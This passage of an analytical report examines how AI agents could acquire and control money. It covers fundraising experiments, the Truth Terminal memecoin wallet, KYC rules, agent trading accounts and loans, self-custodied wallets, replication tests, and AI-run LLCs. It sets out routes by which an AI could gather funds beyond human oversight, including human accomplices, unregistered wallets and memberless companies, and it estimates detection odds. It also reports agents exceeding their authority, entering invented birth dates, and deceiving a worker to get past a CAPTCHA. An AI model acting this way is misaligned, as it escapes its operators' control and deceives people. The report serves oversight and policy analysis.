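| | June version | November version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 17.2p | 21.3p |
| Canvassers | 6.4p | 6.6p |
| AI's result as a multiple of the canvassers' | 2.7 | 3.2 |

The multiple is uncertain. In the June version, the 95% confidence interval for the canvassers runs from zero to 12.8 pence, so the AI's true advantage could be well under three times or far over it. The difference in pence is more certain, at 10.8 pence with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1. The AI got more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

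Some of the rules favoured the AI. The canvassers had to type, couldn't paste in prepared text and couldn't begin a reply while they waited for their partner's message. In the experiments on opinions, an unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12, and debaters who had practised with a coaching tool could match it. Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from producing a lot of relevant text quickly. A charity could use that ability in any online chat, but it would matter less in door-to-door fundraising.

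The effect also faded. When the researchers offered the same people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation no longer made a detectable difference to how much they gave.

### Why a persuasive model can run a weak campaign

A rough formula for a campaign that works through conversations is

money raised = people reached × share who start a conversation × extra gift per conversation

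Hackenburg and colleagues measured the last factor and supplied the first two themselves by paying people to take part. Ten minutes at £12 an hour is £2, roughly ten times what the AI's side of the conversation added to the donation. A canvasser on £140 an hour who held six such conversations would have raised about 40 pence. The £1 limit makes these sums very small, but the experiment was not meant to show that either method pays for itself.

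The participants also had little reason for suspicion. They were in a university study, the charity was well known, and they could donate part of their bonus without giving card details. Donors to the Village had to find the campaign, decide that a fundraiser by AI agents was genuine, and pay with their own money. At 21.3 pence per conversation, an AI would need about 4,700 conversations to raise £1,000. Real donors can give more than £1 (the average gift in the Village's second campaign was $30), but it is unknown how well the result carries over to larger sums.

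Hackenburg and colleagues make much the same point about reach. Platforms try to keep bots out, and few people will spend ten minutes or more in a text chat with a stranger unless someone pays them.

The participants didn't know who was AI, so novelty can't explain the result, and the experiment is the best evidence that current models have real skill at raising money. But it doesn't show how donors would react if they did know. *Donor Perceptions of AI* (Chappell and Koshy, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 1,020 American donors, in which 32.3% said they would be less likely to give after a charity announced that it used AI, and 11.0% said they would be more likely. The share who said less likely has barely changed since 2024, although far more donors now call themselves very familiar with AI. But people don't always act as they say in surveys, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier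 research in which labeling a message as written by AI did not make it less persuasive.

### An AI fundraiser with a university behind it

Unlike the Village's agents, a university already has thousands of former students who know it, their contact details and an established way for them to pay. The American company Givzey sells universities and other charities an AI fundraiser called a Virtual Engagement Officer. Each one looks after about 1,000 donors and contacts them by text, email, video messages from an avatar and notes handwritten by a robot. Donors know that it is an AI. Vezner reports in *Illinois Tech a Frontrunner in AI Fundraising* that Illinois Tech, which named its version Scarlet, was among the first 13 universities to use one.

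The AI fundraisers brought in $2 million across 50 institutions between October 2024 and July 2025, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can AI Raise Money and Not Replace Humans?* (2025). That is $40,000 per institution, but Bucknell University alone accounted for more than $250,000. The totals come from the company, and so do the later ones in The NonProfit Times' *Autonomous AI Fundraisers Already Raising Millions*, Givzey (2026) and Pulse 2.0's *Givzey*:

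| Date | Total raised | Scale at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | $100 | A single gift, to the College of Charleston |
| May 2025 | $1 million | 35,000 donors |
| July 2025 | $2 million | 50 institutions |
| Around late 2025 | Over $4 million | 80,000 donors, 25,000 gifts |
| March 2026 | Over $10 million | |
| Late summer 2026 | Over $20 million | 200 institutions |

Even if these figures are accurate, they don't show how much the AI added, because many of the donors would have given anyway. In an invented example, 300 of a university's 1,000 alumni normally give $100 each, and 330 give in the year the AI contacts them. The company could report $33,000 raised, although the AI added only $3,000. Givzey reports that its average customer gets a return of about four times. If that means $4 in gifts for every $1 in fees, the university in the example would have paid $8,250 to gain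 $3,000.

The company also reports that 43% of the donors its AI contacted gave more than the year before. In any year, some donors raise their gifts without any AI involvement, so the figure needs a comparison group. A university could easily create one by having the AI write to a random half of the alumni who have no human fundraiser assigned to them.

The choice of donors matters for the same reason. Givzey credits Bucknell's success to the "great donors" it assigned to the AI, but those are the people most likely to have given anyway. William & Mary, a university in Virginia, started its AI on people who had never given or seemed unlikely to give much. It raised less than some other universities, but the gifts its AI did raise were more likely to be ones it wouldn't have received otherwise.

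Givzey is generous in what it credits to its AI. In March 2026 it announced that the AI had "closed a $100,000 gift on its own" for La Salle University. Three weeks later, Givzey (2026) described the same gift as a bequest that the AI had learned about after a year-round exchange with a loyal donor. The university hadn't known about it before then. If the donor had already put La Salle in a will, the AI discovered the gift rather than raised it. That discovery is useful to the university, but the money will presumably arrive only when the donor dies.

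The donations go to the institutions, the fees go to Givzey, and the AI has no money of its own. It can use only approved material, and staff can tell it what to promote or take over contact with a promising donor. But supervision is light. Givzey advertises that a manager needs only 10 to 15 minutes a week to oversee an AI that handles 1,000 people who might leave a bequest, or less than a second per donor each week. At Illinois Tech, Scarlet once texted a video to everyone on its list before its supervisor had seen it. The video was fine, but a wrong payment link could go out the same way. In Anthropic's office shop, Claudius gave customers a Venmo account that didn't exist.

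### Truth Terminal's $50,000 grant

In all these campaigns the AI asked for money on behalf of someone else. Truth Terminal is the best-known case of an AI that attracted money for itself. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, had been letting chatbots talk to each other in endless loops. *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025), a BBC article, reports that one of these conversations, with some goading from Ayrey, produced a mock scripture about an obscene picture from the early internet. In 2024 Ayrey gave a bot in the same spirit its own account on X, formerly Twitter, where it posted crude jokes and thoughts about its own existence.

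The journalist Burt Helm writes that the bot had only a few dozen followers until that summer, when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen began to follow and flatter it. In July they negotiated a grant in public, and Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reported at the time that Ayrey confirmed the gift. Ayrey said the bot wrote its own posts, but that he filtered its replies before they appeared.

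In October 2024 someone else created a memecoin called GOAT, named after the picture in the mock scripture, and the bot endorsed it. The coin's market value rose to just under $300 million in about a week, and the bot's wallet held more than $500,000, according to Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*. According to IQ.wiki, a cryptocurrency encyclopedia and a weaker source, the wallet held 1.93 million GOAT and was worth over $832,000 when the coin's market value had passed $400 million. That value later exceeded $1 billion but had fallen to about $80 million by October 2025.

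These sums fit together. GOAT has a supply of about one billion coins, so its price is the market value divided by a billion. If the wallet kept all its GOAT, the coins were worth roughly this much:

| Market value of GOAT | Price of one coin | Value of 1.93 million coins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $300 million | $0.30 | $579,000 |
| $400 million | $0.40 | $772,000 |
| $1 billion | $1.00 | $1,930,000 |
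| $80 million | $0.08 | $154,000 |

The bot was therefore a millionaire on paper, at least for a while, but it could not have sold the coins for that much. Memecoins often trade against a shared pool of coins and money. If the pool holds x coins and y dollars, a trader who sells n coins receives, before fees,

y × n / (x + n)

If a pool held 5 million GOAT and $5 million, the price would be $1. Selling 1.93 million coins would bring in $1.39 million instead of $1.93 million and push the price down to 52 cents. In reality the price would probably have fallen further, because buyers who had followed the bot's endorsement would have seen it sell.

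### Who earned the money, and who held it

Ayrey was in charge throughout. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* points out that he could change the bot's code or shut it down at any time. It also argues that Andreessen knew he was giving the money to Ayrey and played along with the idea of an independent AI as a joke. In a post quoted by IQ.wiki, Ayrey wrote that he managed the wallet himself and would transfer it to a legal entity. *Truth Terminal*, an article from December 2024, describes a stricter arrangement in which a council also had to approve withdrawals. Ayrey has since set up a legal body for the bot's assets. Under all of these arrangements, the bot could spend money only if people agreed.

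The bot seems to deserve little credit for skill at fundraising. It was funny enough to catch Andreessen's attention, and without its strange posts there would have been no GOAT. But Ayrey shaped and filtered what it wrote, Andreessen brought it an audience, and a stranger created the coin. Buyers then drove up the price, many presumably hoping to resell for more. The novelty of being first also helped a lot, and no later bot can have that advantage. Blockworks wrote that the bot was about to become the first AI millionaire.

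Even so, Andreessen's $50,000 was 20 times what the two Village campaigns together raised from all their donors. Carlsmith's list of ways an AI could get money includes gaining influence over wealthy people. Andreessen's gift is only a mild example, since he chose to give it and could easily afford it, but it suggests that an AI might raise more by charming a few millionaires than by appealing to the public.

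The wallet's design did not require Ayrey to keep control of it. If he had let Truth Terminal send money as freely as Lobstar Wilde could, it would have had well over $1 million to send when GOAT was valued at $1 billion, and no bank would have had to approve its transfers.

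## Identity checks and accounts that agents can use

Truth Terminal's money was in cryptocurrency, which it could hold without a bank. Know-your-customer (KYC) laws require banks, brokers and exchanges to establish who their customers are before and while serving them. To use an ordinary account, an AI would have to pass such a check or use an account that someone else had opened.

### What an American bank has to collect

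The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, sets the international standard for identity checks. Its Recommendation 10 says banks should identify each customer, check the identity against reliable and independent sources, find out which humans ultimately own or control a company, and monitor the account. It also rules out anonymous accounts. The FATF cannot bind banks directly, so each country writes its own rules.

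The American procedure is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Customer identification program requirements for banks*. At a minimum, a bank has to do the following:

1. Before it opens the account, it obtains the customer's name, address and identification number, and for a human being also the date of birth.
2. Within a reasonable time after opening, it verifies the identity. It can use documents, such as a passport or a company's certified founding papers, or compare the details with a credit agency or a public database.
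3. It checks whether the customer is on the government's lists of known or suspected terrorists.
4. If it cannot form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is, it follows written procedures for refusing or closing the account and for reporting the matter to the authorities.
5. It keeps the identifying details for five years after the account closes.

An AI model has very little to put on the form:

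| | Human being | Company | AI model on its own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name | Legal name | Registered name | A product name |
| Date of birth | Required | Not required | None |
| Address | Home or business | Place of business | None |
| Identification number | Taxpayer number, or for foreigners a passport or similar number | Taxpayer number, or for foreign companies other official papers | None |

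The details are missing because the rule provides for only two kinds of customer, individuals and bodies such as corporations, partnerships and trusts, and a model is neither.

An agent can still do the paperwork for somebody else's account. When an agent opens an account on behalf of another person, the FFIEC's manual for American bank examiners, *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, treats that person as the customer. The manual means "agent" in the legal sense, such as a lawyer acting for a client, but the result would presumably be the same for an AI.

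The Miami Herald's *Meow now lets AI agents open a business account and move money* describes a platform that Meow Technologies launched in April 2026, where an agent can apply for a business account, complete the KYC checks, issue cards and send wires, all from one prompt. Under the American rules, however, the customer would still be the business, and the bank would still need the identities of the people behind it.

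### Who stands behind a company

A company's beneficial owners are the human beings who ultimately own or control it. American banks had no general duty to identify them until 2016, when FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, issued *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions*. The rule was meant to stop criminals from using companies to bank anonymously and to bring the country closer to international standards.

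The Code of Federal Regulations' *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* contains two tests. Under the ownership test, the company names every individual who owns 25% or more of it, directly or indirectly. There can be at most four such people. Under the control test, it names one individual with significant responsibility for running it, such as the chief executive.

A company has to name everyone who owns at least 25% of it, plus the person who runs it. If Ana owns 60%, Ben 30% and Carla 10%, the company names Ana and Ben as owners. If five people own 20% each, it names only the person who runs it. Some customers, including regulated banks and companies with listed shares, are exempt from both requirements.

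The control test matters more for AI because a company can have no large owner but must name someone who manages it. A company that let an agent make every decision would have trouble naming such a person truthfully.

The bank must verify that the people on the form exist and are who they claim to be. It may accept the company's statement that these are the real owners, unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on that statement. The person who opens the account must certify that the information is correct to the best of their knowledge. The rule therefore identifies the people who vouch for a company more reliably than it identifies who makes the company's decisions.

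### Watching the account afterwards

Banks also have to learn what a customer's business is, so that they can recognise payments that don't fit, and they have to report suspicious ones to FinCEN. Large transfers from Andon Café to a cryptocurrency exchange would look odd, for example, because a café mostly pays for food, wages and rent. The same transfers from a trading firm might look normal.

This kind of monitoring looks for signs of crime. If an agent uses a software company's money to rent computing power, the payments look like those of any other software company, whether or not a person chose to make them.

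American regulators have loosened several of these rules. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from a separate duty to report their owners to the government. In June 2025, regulators allowed banks to get a customer's taxpayer number from a third party. Since 13 February 2026, FinCEN has no longer required banks to check a company's owners every time the company opens another account, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy. A bank must still check them when the company opens its first account, when the bank learns facts that cast doubt on the earlier information, and whenever the bank's own risk procedures call for it.

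Suppose a company opens an account in January, changes hands in June and opens another account in July. Under the 2016 rule, the bank would have had to ask about the owners again in July, but now it might not. FinCEN argues that this removes duplicate paperwork without weakening the safeguards, and banks must still monitor payments. But control of a company can change without causing unusual payments, especially if an agent gradually takes over decisions from a manager who is still named on the form.

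### Trading accounts and cards for agents

Several companies serve agents within these rules by having a person pass the identity check and then connect an agent to an account. SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (2026) reported the launch of one such service on 11 June 2026 and called it a separate account built for agents. However, Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, says in its launch post that the agent can either have its own isolated portfolio or use the customer's main account. The customer is the account holder in both cases.

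Coinbase compared the arrangement to giving someone a gift card rather than a bank account, but at launch it had only promised rules on the size of trades. Its current documentation describes two limits, one on the value of a single order and one on all orders within 24 hours. Coinbase's servers enforce these limits, so neither the agent nor a prompt can change them.

An agent limited to $200 per order and $1,000 per day could place five full-size orders in 24 hours, and Coinbase would refuse a sixth. These limits apply only if the customer sets them, and they don't cover closing a position or converting one currency into another.

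The more important control is that the agent cannot withdraw money, except to pay sellers of trading data on Coinbase's approved list up to 5 USDC (about $5) at a time. USDC is a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep the value of a currency. A customer can tell the agent to spend no more than $20 on research, but Coinbase's servers do not enforce that limit. Two hundred payments could add up to about $1,000 unless another control stopped them. The agent could waste the money on data but could not send it to a wallet of its own.

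The app partly determines whether the customer sees a trade before it happens. Coinbase found in its own tests that Claude showed the order and asked for confirmation, while ChatGPT placed it in one step. The desktop version of Claude refused most orders that the web version would place.

Robinhood, a brokerage popular with small investors, opened to agents on 27 May 2026. An agent can trade only with money that the customer has deposited in a dedicated account (Robinhood, 2026). The customer gets a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* classes the dedicated account as an ordinary individual account, and a customer must already have another individual account in good standing to open it. The agent can read the details of all the customer's accounts, including those it can't trade in.

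Robinhood also offers a virtual credit card for agents, which gives them more freedom than the trading account because they can pay outside businesses. Customers set the spending limit and choose whether to require approval for each purchase. If a customer sets a limit of $500 a month, turns approvals off and stops checking the purchases, the agent can spend up to that limit as it chooses. The agent has less money to spend freely if the customer reads the notifications.

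A $500 monthly limit on a card keeps one agent's spending small, but it does not cap the total that agents running the same model can spend. Many customers use the same few models. If 100,000 customers gave such cards to agents running one model, the combined limit would be $50 million a month. To use that money for a shared purpose, the agents would have to coordinate without the customers, the card issuer or the model's developer noticing, which seems unlikely at that scale.

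### When an agent exceeds its authority

FINRA, which oversees American brokers under the federal markets regulator, warned about agents in its 2026 oversight report. The report's *GenAI* section lists the risks that an agent will act without human approval or "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority". It also says that poorly designed rewards could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors. FINRA suggests that firms track what agents do, restrict what they can reach and decide where a person has to be involved. It repeated the warning in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*.

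These are described as possible risks, but examples have since occurred in trials with real money. A DXRG trading agent kept following a strategy that its user had deleted, and Qwen sent strangers unauthorised invoices.

FINRA wrote for firms that develop or use agents, before Robinhood and Coinbase launched their accounts. Robinhood customers bring their own agents, which the company says it does not supervise or audit. Its support team can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did, but only after something has gone wrong. Robinhood advertises that customers can disconnect an agent with one tap, but it warns in its risk disclosure that AI-driven strategies may be hard to stop in real time. Both can be true, because an agent can place a bad order faster than a customer can read a notification.

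Customers bear the losses from their agents' trades. Finder reviewed the terms of Robinhood, Coinbase, Public, SoFi and Webull and found that all five place the risk of investment decisions on the account holder. The insurance that protects customers when an American broker fails does not cover an agent's bad trades. Miczulski reports in *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* that seven Democratic members of Congress asked the Securities and Exchange Commission in June 2026 how it would police trading by AI agents.

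Other firms block outside agents from their customers' accounts. Cohen (2026), in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*, reports that the broker Charles Schwab and the bank JPMorgan Chase do this, and that Citigroup and Bank of America have similar limits. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, told financial advisers that a particular agent might try to log in 30 to 50 times a week. He took the low numbers as a sign that clients have little interest in such agents. But Schwab can count only the attempts it recognises, and an agent that logs in with a client's password may look much like the client.

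Schwab also has a commercial reason to keep rivals' agents out, since its shares fell more than 6% in one session over fears about Muse, an agent from Meta. It lets some clients trade through AI models over connections it controls, but the models cannot move money. Coinbase sets nearly the same limit, and so did Nof1 and DXRG in their trading contests.

### A loan with a human operator behind it

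In spring 2026, the start-up Bank of Bots announced what it described as the first loan to an AI agent. Its chief executive, Adam Wininger, said that a machine now had its own financial identity. But the agent's human operator had first completed the KYC check. According to FF News' *Bank of Bots Emerges from Stealth to Launch the First Financial Infrastructure* (2026), the agent then applied for the loan, signed the agreement with its own cryptographic key and received USDC in a self-custodied wallet, and nobody had to approve these steps as they happened.

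The announcement does not give the size of the loan. The agent's ability to spend the money afterwards matters more than its signature on the agreement. The company's instructions for agents, published as ClawHub's *Bankofbots*, describe two arrangements that give people very different amounts of control.

The standard arrangement for agents that spend money is a shared wallet with three keys, one key each for the agent, its operator and Bank of Bots. Any two key holders can move the money, so the agent needs one of the others to sign, but the operator and Bank of Bots can move it without the agent.

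Loans work differently. An administrator at Bank of Bots funds the request, the agent signs the terms, and the money goes to the agent's own wallet, for which it needs no second signature. The operator can cap or block further borrowing, and a "kill switch" freezes loan operations, but neither brings back money that the agent has already received. (The announcement describes the wallet that received the first loan as a "Safe", the type of wallet that can require several signatures, so that loan may have had tighter control.)

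The operator can probably intervene, because the software keeps the agent's key on the computer where the agent runs. Whoever controls that computer can presumably stop the agent or use the key. If nobody does so in time, the agent can direct the whole loan, even though it earned none of the money and is supposed to repay it.

| | Who passed the check | Where the agent can send money | What a person can do |
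| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coinbase for Agents | The customer | Approved data sellers, up to 5 USDC per payment | Limit orders, revoke access |
| Robinhood trading account | The customer | Robinhood describes trading only | Disconnect the agent |
| Robinhood virtual card | The customer | Businesses that take the card, up to its limit | Require approvals, delete the card |
| Bank of Bots loan | The operator | Anywhere, once the money is in the agent's own wallet | Block further loans, stop the agent's computer |

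### What a self-custodied wallet changes

On 9 March 2026, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, predicted that more AI agents than humans would soon be making transactions. "They can't open a bank account, but they can own a crypto wallet," he wrote, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *AI agents may soon outnumber humans in payments*. His reason, according to FinTech Weekly (2026), is that agents cannot satisfy KYC rules, while creating a wallet requires no identity check. Coinbase had launched wallets for agents the month before, so Armstrong has an interest in this argument, but he is right about how wallets work.

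Software can create a wallet without any company's approval. It picks a secret key at random from roughly 2^256 possibilities, a 78-digit number, which makes the key practically impossible for anyone else to guess. It then computes a public address from the key, using a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone can send money to that address. To spend the money, the holder signs a transfer with the key, and the network checks the signature.

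It is too strong to say that an agent owns the money in a wallet just because it holds the key. A developer who can read the agent's files can hold the key too, and either of them can then spend the money. A wallet gives an agent independent control only if nobody else has the key and nobody can shut the agent down.

The identity check usually comes later, when someone turns cryptocurrency into bank money. The FATF extended its standards to cryptocurrency exchanges in 2019, and American exchanges that deal in dollars have to identify their customers much as banks do. An agent would therefore need an account in a person's or company's name to move $50,000 from a wallet into the banking system.

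An agent could also spend the cryptocurrency directly. Coinbase's payment system x402, which its agents use to buy data, lets software pay online services in USDC for each request. As more sellers accept such payments, an agent needs a bank less. Today, buying data or computing power this way would be much easier for an agent than paying an employee, renting a building or buying a factory. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that tries to open a Bitcoin wallet, and assumes that people catch the attempt. No bank or exchange will notice when software creates a wallet, so the lab has to watch the agent.

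Companies that issue stablecoins can have a further control over them. Circle, which issues USDC, can block an address so that the tokens there can no longer move. The GENIUS Act, an American law from July 2025, requires the issuers it covers to be able to freeze or destroy tokens under a lawful order. Both x402 and Bank of Bots' loans use USDC, so Circle could freeze USDC in either system even if only the agent held the key. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that could freeze them, but their prices swing so much that they are a poor way to hold a budget.

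Freezing funds also requires someone to identify the right address. Blockchains help because they record every transfer publicly and permanently. The record shows addresses instead of names, but when money reaches an exchange, investigators can ask who holds the account. In February 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that it had seized about 94,000 bitcoin, then worth $3.6 billion, that a hacker had stolen from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016. Recovering the money took more than five years, even though it was traceable throughout. A public record makes it hard to hide money permanently, but an AI trying to gain power might need the money for only a few weeks.

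Some people want agents' wallets supervised from the start. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, lists possible rules such as compulsory registration of wallets that agents control, caps on their value, alerts for unusual activity and emergency powers to cut off agents. It suggests that regulators could relax the rules later if fears about agents prove exaggerated.

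Registration alone would do little about an agent that never registers its wallet. Registration would be more effective if exchanges and sellers refused money from unregistered wallets, but they would first have to tell an agent's wallet from a person's, and the addresses look the same. Caps and alerts are easier to apply where a company already stands between the agent and the money, as Coinbase does.

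### What tests of models found

In 2023, ARC Evals, now called METR, gave four simple agents 12 tasks related to acquiring resources on their own, such as an account or a server, and copying themselves to other computers. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, tested models on 20 groups of tasks. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of them. Models could rent servers from cloud companies but struggled with identity checks.

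Those scores are generous, since a model passed a task if any one of ten attempts succeeded. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − (1 − p)^10

which reaches 50% when p is only 6.7%. Ten tries may be realistic for renting a server. They are less so for a bank, which can refuse an applicant after one failed check and report the attempt.

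The same institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes tests of simplified versions of the early steps, including the identity checks needed to buy computing power. Success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%. The institute did not think that models could yet complete the whole sequence undetected in the real world. All these models are now old, so the finding that models from early 2025 struggled with identity checks is weak evidence about models from late 2026.

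The business trials of 2026 provide limited evidence on whether agents can pass identity checks, because the organisers supplied the bank accounts and payment cards. The agents did run into the simpler barriers that websites use against bots. Login errors kept Saul from buying advertisements, LinkedIn banned HurumoAI's agents, and Luna reports that it cannot create accounts on some sites. These failures suggest that ordinary websites were still a serious obstacle in 2026, but a ban on bots differs from a check of identity papers.

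Results also depend on what a model is willing to do. In Andon Labs' contest, GPT-6.2 Astra would not accept a website's terms of service on behalf of a business, while Gemini entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms. A model that refuses to give false details will fail an identity check however capable it is, so a low score could reflect good behaviour or a lack of skill.

### When someone else supplies the identity

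An AI does not need to pass an identity check if a person passes it instead. That person could be a willing accomplice, someone paid to do it, or someone who doesn't know what the account is for. Karnofsky imagined human allies who rent servers and buy property for AIs. Before GPT-4's release in 2023, ARC Evals found that the model, with some help from testers, could get an online worker to solve an anti-bot puzzle by pretending to be a person with poor eyesight. Lending someone a bank account is a far bigger favour than solving a puzzle, but current models are also much more persuasive than GPT-4 was.

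*Stephen T independent response* warns about agents that operate under stolen or invented identities. Stephen T also expects fraudsters to trick people into giving an agent wider permission than they intended. This is one person's opinion, submitted to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), and not a finding of the Board. But it identifies a real weakness, because a bank can verify an account holder perfectly and still not know who or what is giving the instructions.

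However, using a borrowed identity creates risks for the AI. The account holder has the legal claim to the money and can keep it, close the account or go to the police. The bank must keep the person's details on file for years after the account closes. Someone who took part without understanding why may find out later, and a paid accomplice may accept a better offer.

The risk grows with the number of people. Suppose that each helper has a 2% chance per month of backing out, noticing something or attracting the bank's attention, independently of the others. (The 2% is invented.) With n helpers over m months, the chance that nothing goes wrong is

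0.98^(n × m)

The chance that every account survives a year is 78% with one helper and 9% with ten. The AI would not need all ten accounts, and on average it would still have about eight at the end of the year. The main risk to the AI is that investigators who discover one account could find the rest, because payments between the accounts leave records at every bank involved.

This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could secretly build up a large fortune in bank accounts. It is a weaker reason to doubt that an AI could gather small sums over short periods, because a single helper could do a lot of damage in a month and investigators usually arrive after the money has gone.

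An account holder doesn't have to hide anything either. A customer can lawfully open an agent account, turn off approvals and stop paying attention. The bank's records would then show a known customer spending their own money, but not that the customer had no idea what it was for.

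## Companies run by AI, from an Ohio LLC to Delaware's proposal

A person who lends an AI a bank account can keep the money. A company might solve this problem, because the law treats it as a person in its own right, which can own property, sign contracts, hold accounts and outlive its founder. An AI can do none of this in its own name, which is why Andon Labs, rather than Luna, employs the staff of the San Francisco shop.

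Many small American businesses are limited liability companies (LLCs). To create one, someone files a short form with a state, pays a fee and names an agent there who can receive legal papers. The owners, called members, usually have an operating agreement, a private contract that settles who manages the company and who gets the profits. If an LLC has $5,000 and owes $50,000, its creditors can normally take the $5,000 but not the members' houses.

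An AI that runs an LLC can therefore act through the company, but the profits still belong to the members. The AI could gather money for itself this way only if the members had left or never checked on the company.

### What Manfred did in Ohio

In May 2026 ClawBank, which builds financial services for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed Aineko LLC in Ohio without direct instruction. Griffin (2026) reports in *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account* that Manfred also obtained an Employer Identification Number (EIN), which the US tax authority gives to businesses, and held an insured bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet. According to Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet*, Justice Conder, the developer behind ClawBank, called this the first case of its kind "to the company's knowledge".

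A business applying for a tax number must give the IRS, the US tax authority, the name and taxpayer number of a "responsible party", the person who controls the business. Since 13 May 2019, this has had to be an individual, according to Foster Garvey's *The IRS Continues Taking Measures to Enhance Security* (2019). The National Law Review mentions an exception for government bodies, which doesn't apply to Manfred. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) concludes that either ClawBank named Conder or another human, which means Manfred is not officially in control, or the form contained false statements.

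The first is much more likely, and it is compatible with most of what ClawBank announced. The IRS looks for someone with the authority to direct the company, and that person need not make the daily decisions. Conder could have this authority and still have let Manfred fill in the forms with Conder's details, as a company formation service does for a fee.

Conder's role is less clear. BlockEden.xyz describes a single-member LLC, and the member was presumably Conder or a company of his, since only people and legal entities can be members. rentierdigital's *An AI Just Got a Bank Account* reports that he signed as the company's legal guarantor and would be liable for its debts, but it is a poor source because it also claims that no human signature was necessary. The Ohio form wouldn't settle the matter either, because it doesn't require the members' names.

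Government Technology reported that Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, had said before these events that AI could be used to raise money or buy companies but probably not to start an LLC, because that process involves "human touches." Manfred's case fits this view if Conder supplied them.

Other companies now sell the same service. Meow, whose agents could already apply for bank accounts, added company formation on 28 May. Arvanaghi (2026) writes in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* that until that day an agent could not form a business that holds its own money, but ClawBank had claimed four weeks earlier that an agent could. Meow advertises that each agent can run its own LLC with its own account and card.

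### A company whose last member leaves

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that existing law lets the human drop out altogether. His method goes like this:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The agreement also provides that the company will continue without members.
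4. The person withdraws.

The company would still own its property and could still sign contracts, but only the software would direct it.

The third step is the doubtful one, because many states have adopted a model statute that dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without a member. The statute lists the rules that an operating agreement may not change, and the 90-day rule is not on the list, so Bayern concludes that the agreement can override it. If that failed, two LLCs could own each other, so that each would always have a member.

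An LLC without members would remove the objection that an AI's profits belong to its employer, because nobody has a claim to such a company's profits. If the company earned $20,000, the AI running it could spend the full amount.

Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted Bayern's reading in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) and found it alarming. He expects companies without human controllers to do best in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. Software could also trade under a company's name without its suppliers having to know they are dealing with software. LoPucki doubts that any one government could prevent this, because a company can move its registration to another state or country, and governments compete for the fees companies pay.

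Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, disputed Bayern's reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*. He thinks courts would not let rules meant for ordinary businesses indirectly turn software into a legal person. Bayern answered in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that LLC law is deliberately flexible and that his argument doesn't depend on whether machines deserve rights.

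Scherer seems more likely to win in court, because judges dislike results that no legislature wanted. There is also a practical obstacle, since a company must tell the IRS within 60 days when its responsible party changes, and this company would have nobody to name. But a court can rule only after someone notices that the members have left. An AI could also avoid the legal problem if the founder remained a member and never looked at the accounts, though the founder might later start checking them.

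Legislators could also allow an AI to own property directly. Rhee (2024) argues in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* that the law could make AI a legal person, as it once did with companies, and that an AI could then be a director, manager or member of a firm. Membership would matter most for gathering money, because members are entitled to the profits. Idaho and Utah have instead passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, and Ohio legislators have proposed one. A ban on personhood alone would not stop an AI from running an LLC, because the LLC is already a legal person.

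### Who has to name the owners

LoPucki also warned that American governments cannot tell who controls the companies they register. Congress addressed this in 2021 with the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to report their owners and controllers to FinCEN. FinCEN expected about 32 million companies to report in the first year. In March 2025 it exempted domestic companies, so only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still have to report.

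A federal appeals court upheld the Act in December 2025, so the Treasury could bring back the duty without a new law. New York also has an ownership law, in effect since January 2026. It covers only LLCs formed abroad, because the governor vetoed an amendment that would have extended it to American ones.

Under the 2025 rule, an LLC like Aineko doesn't have to report its owners to FinCEN. The IRS still asks for a responsible party when a company applies for an EIN, and a bank still asks who is behind a company that opens its first account. But a single-member LLC without employees often doesn't need an EIN, and it doesn't need a bank if it keeps its money in a self-custodied wallet. Such a company could trade for a long time before any authority asked who was in charge.

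The old reporting duty would have helped only partly. Companies had to report the people who controlled them, so a company controlled by software would at least have given investigators the name of its inattentive founder.

### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

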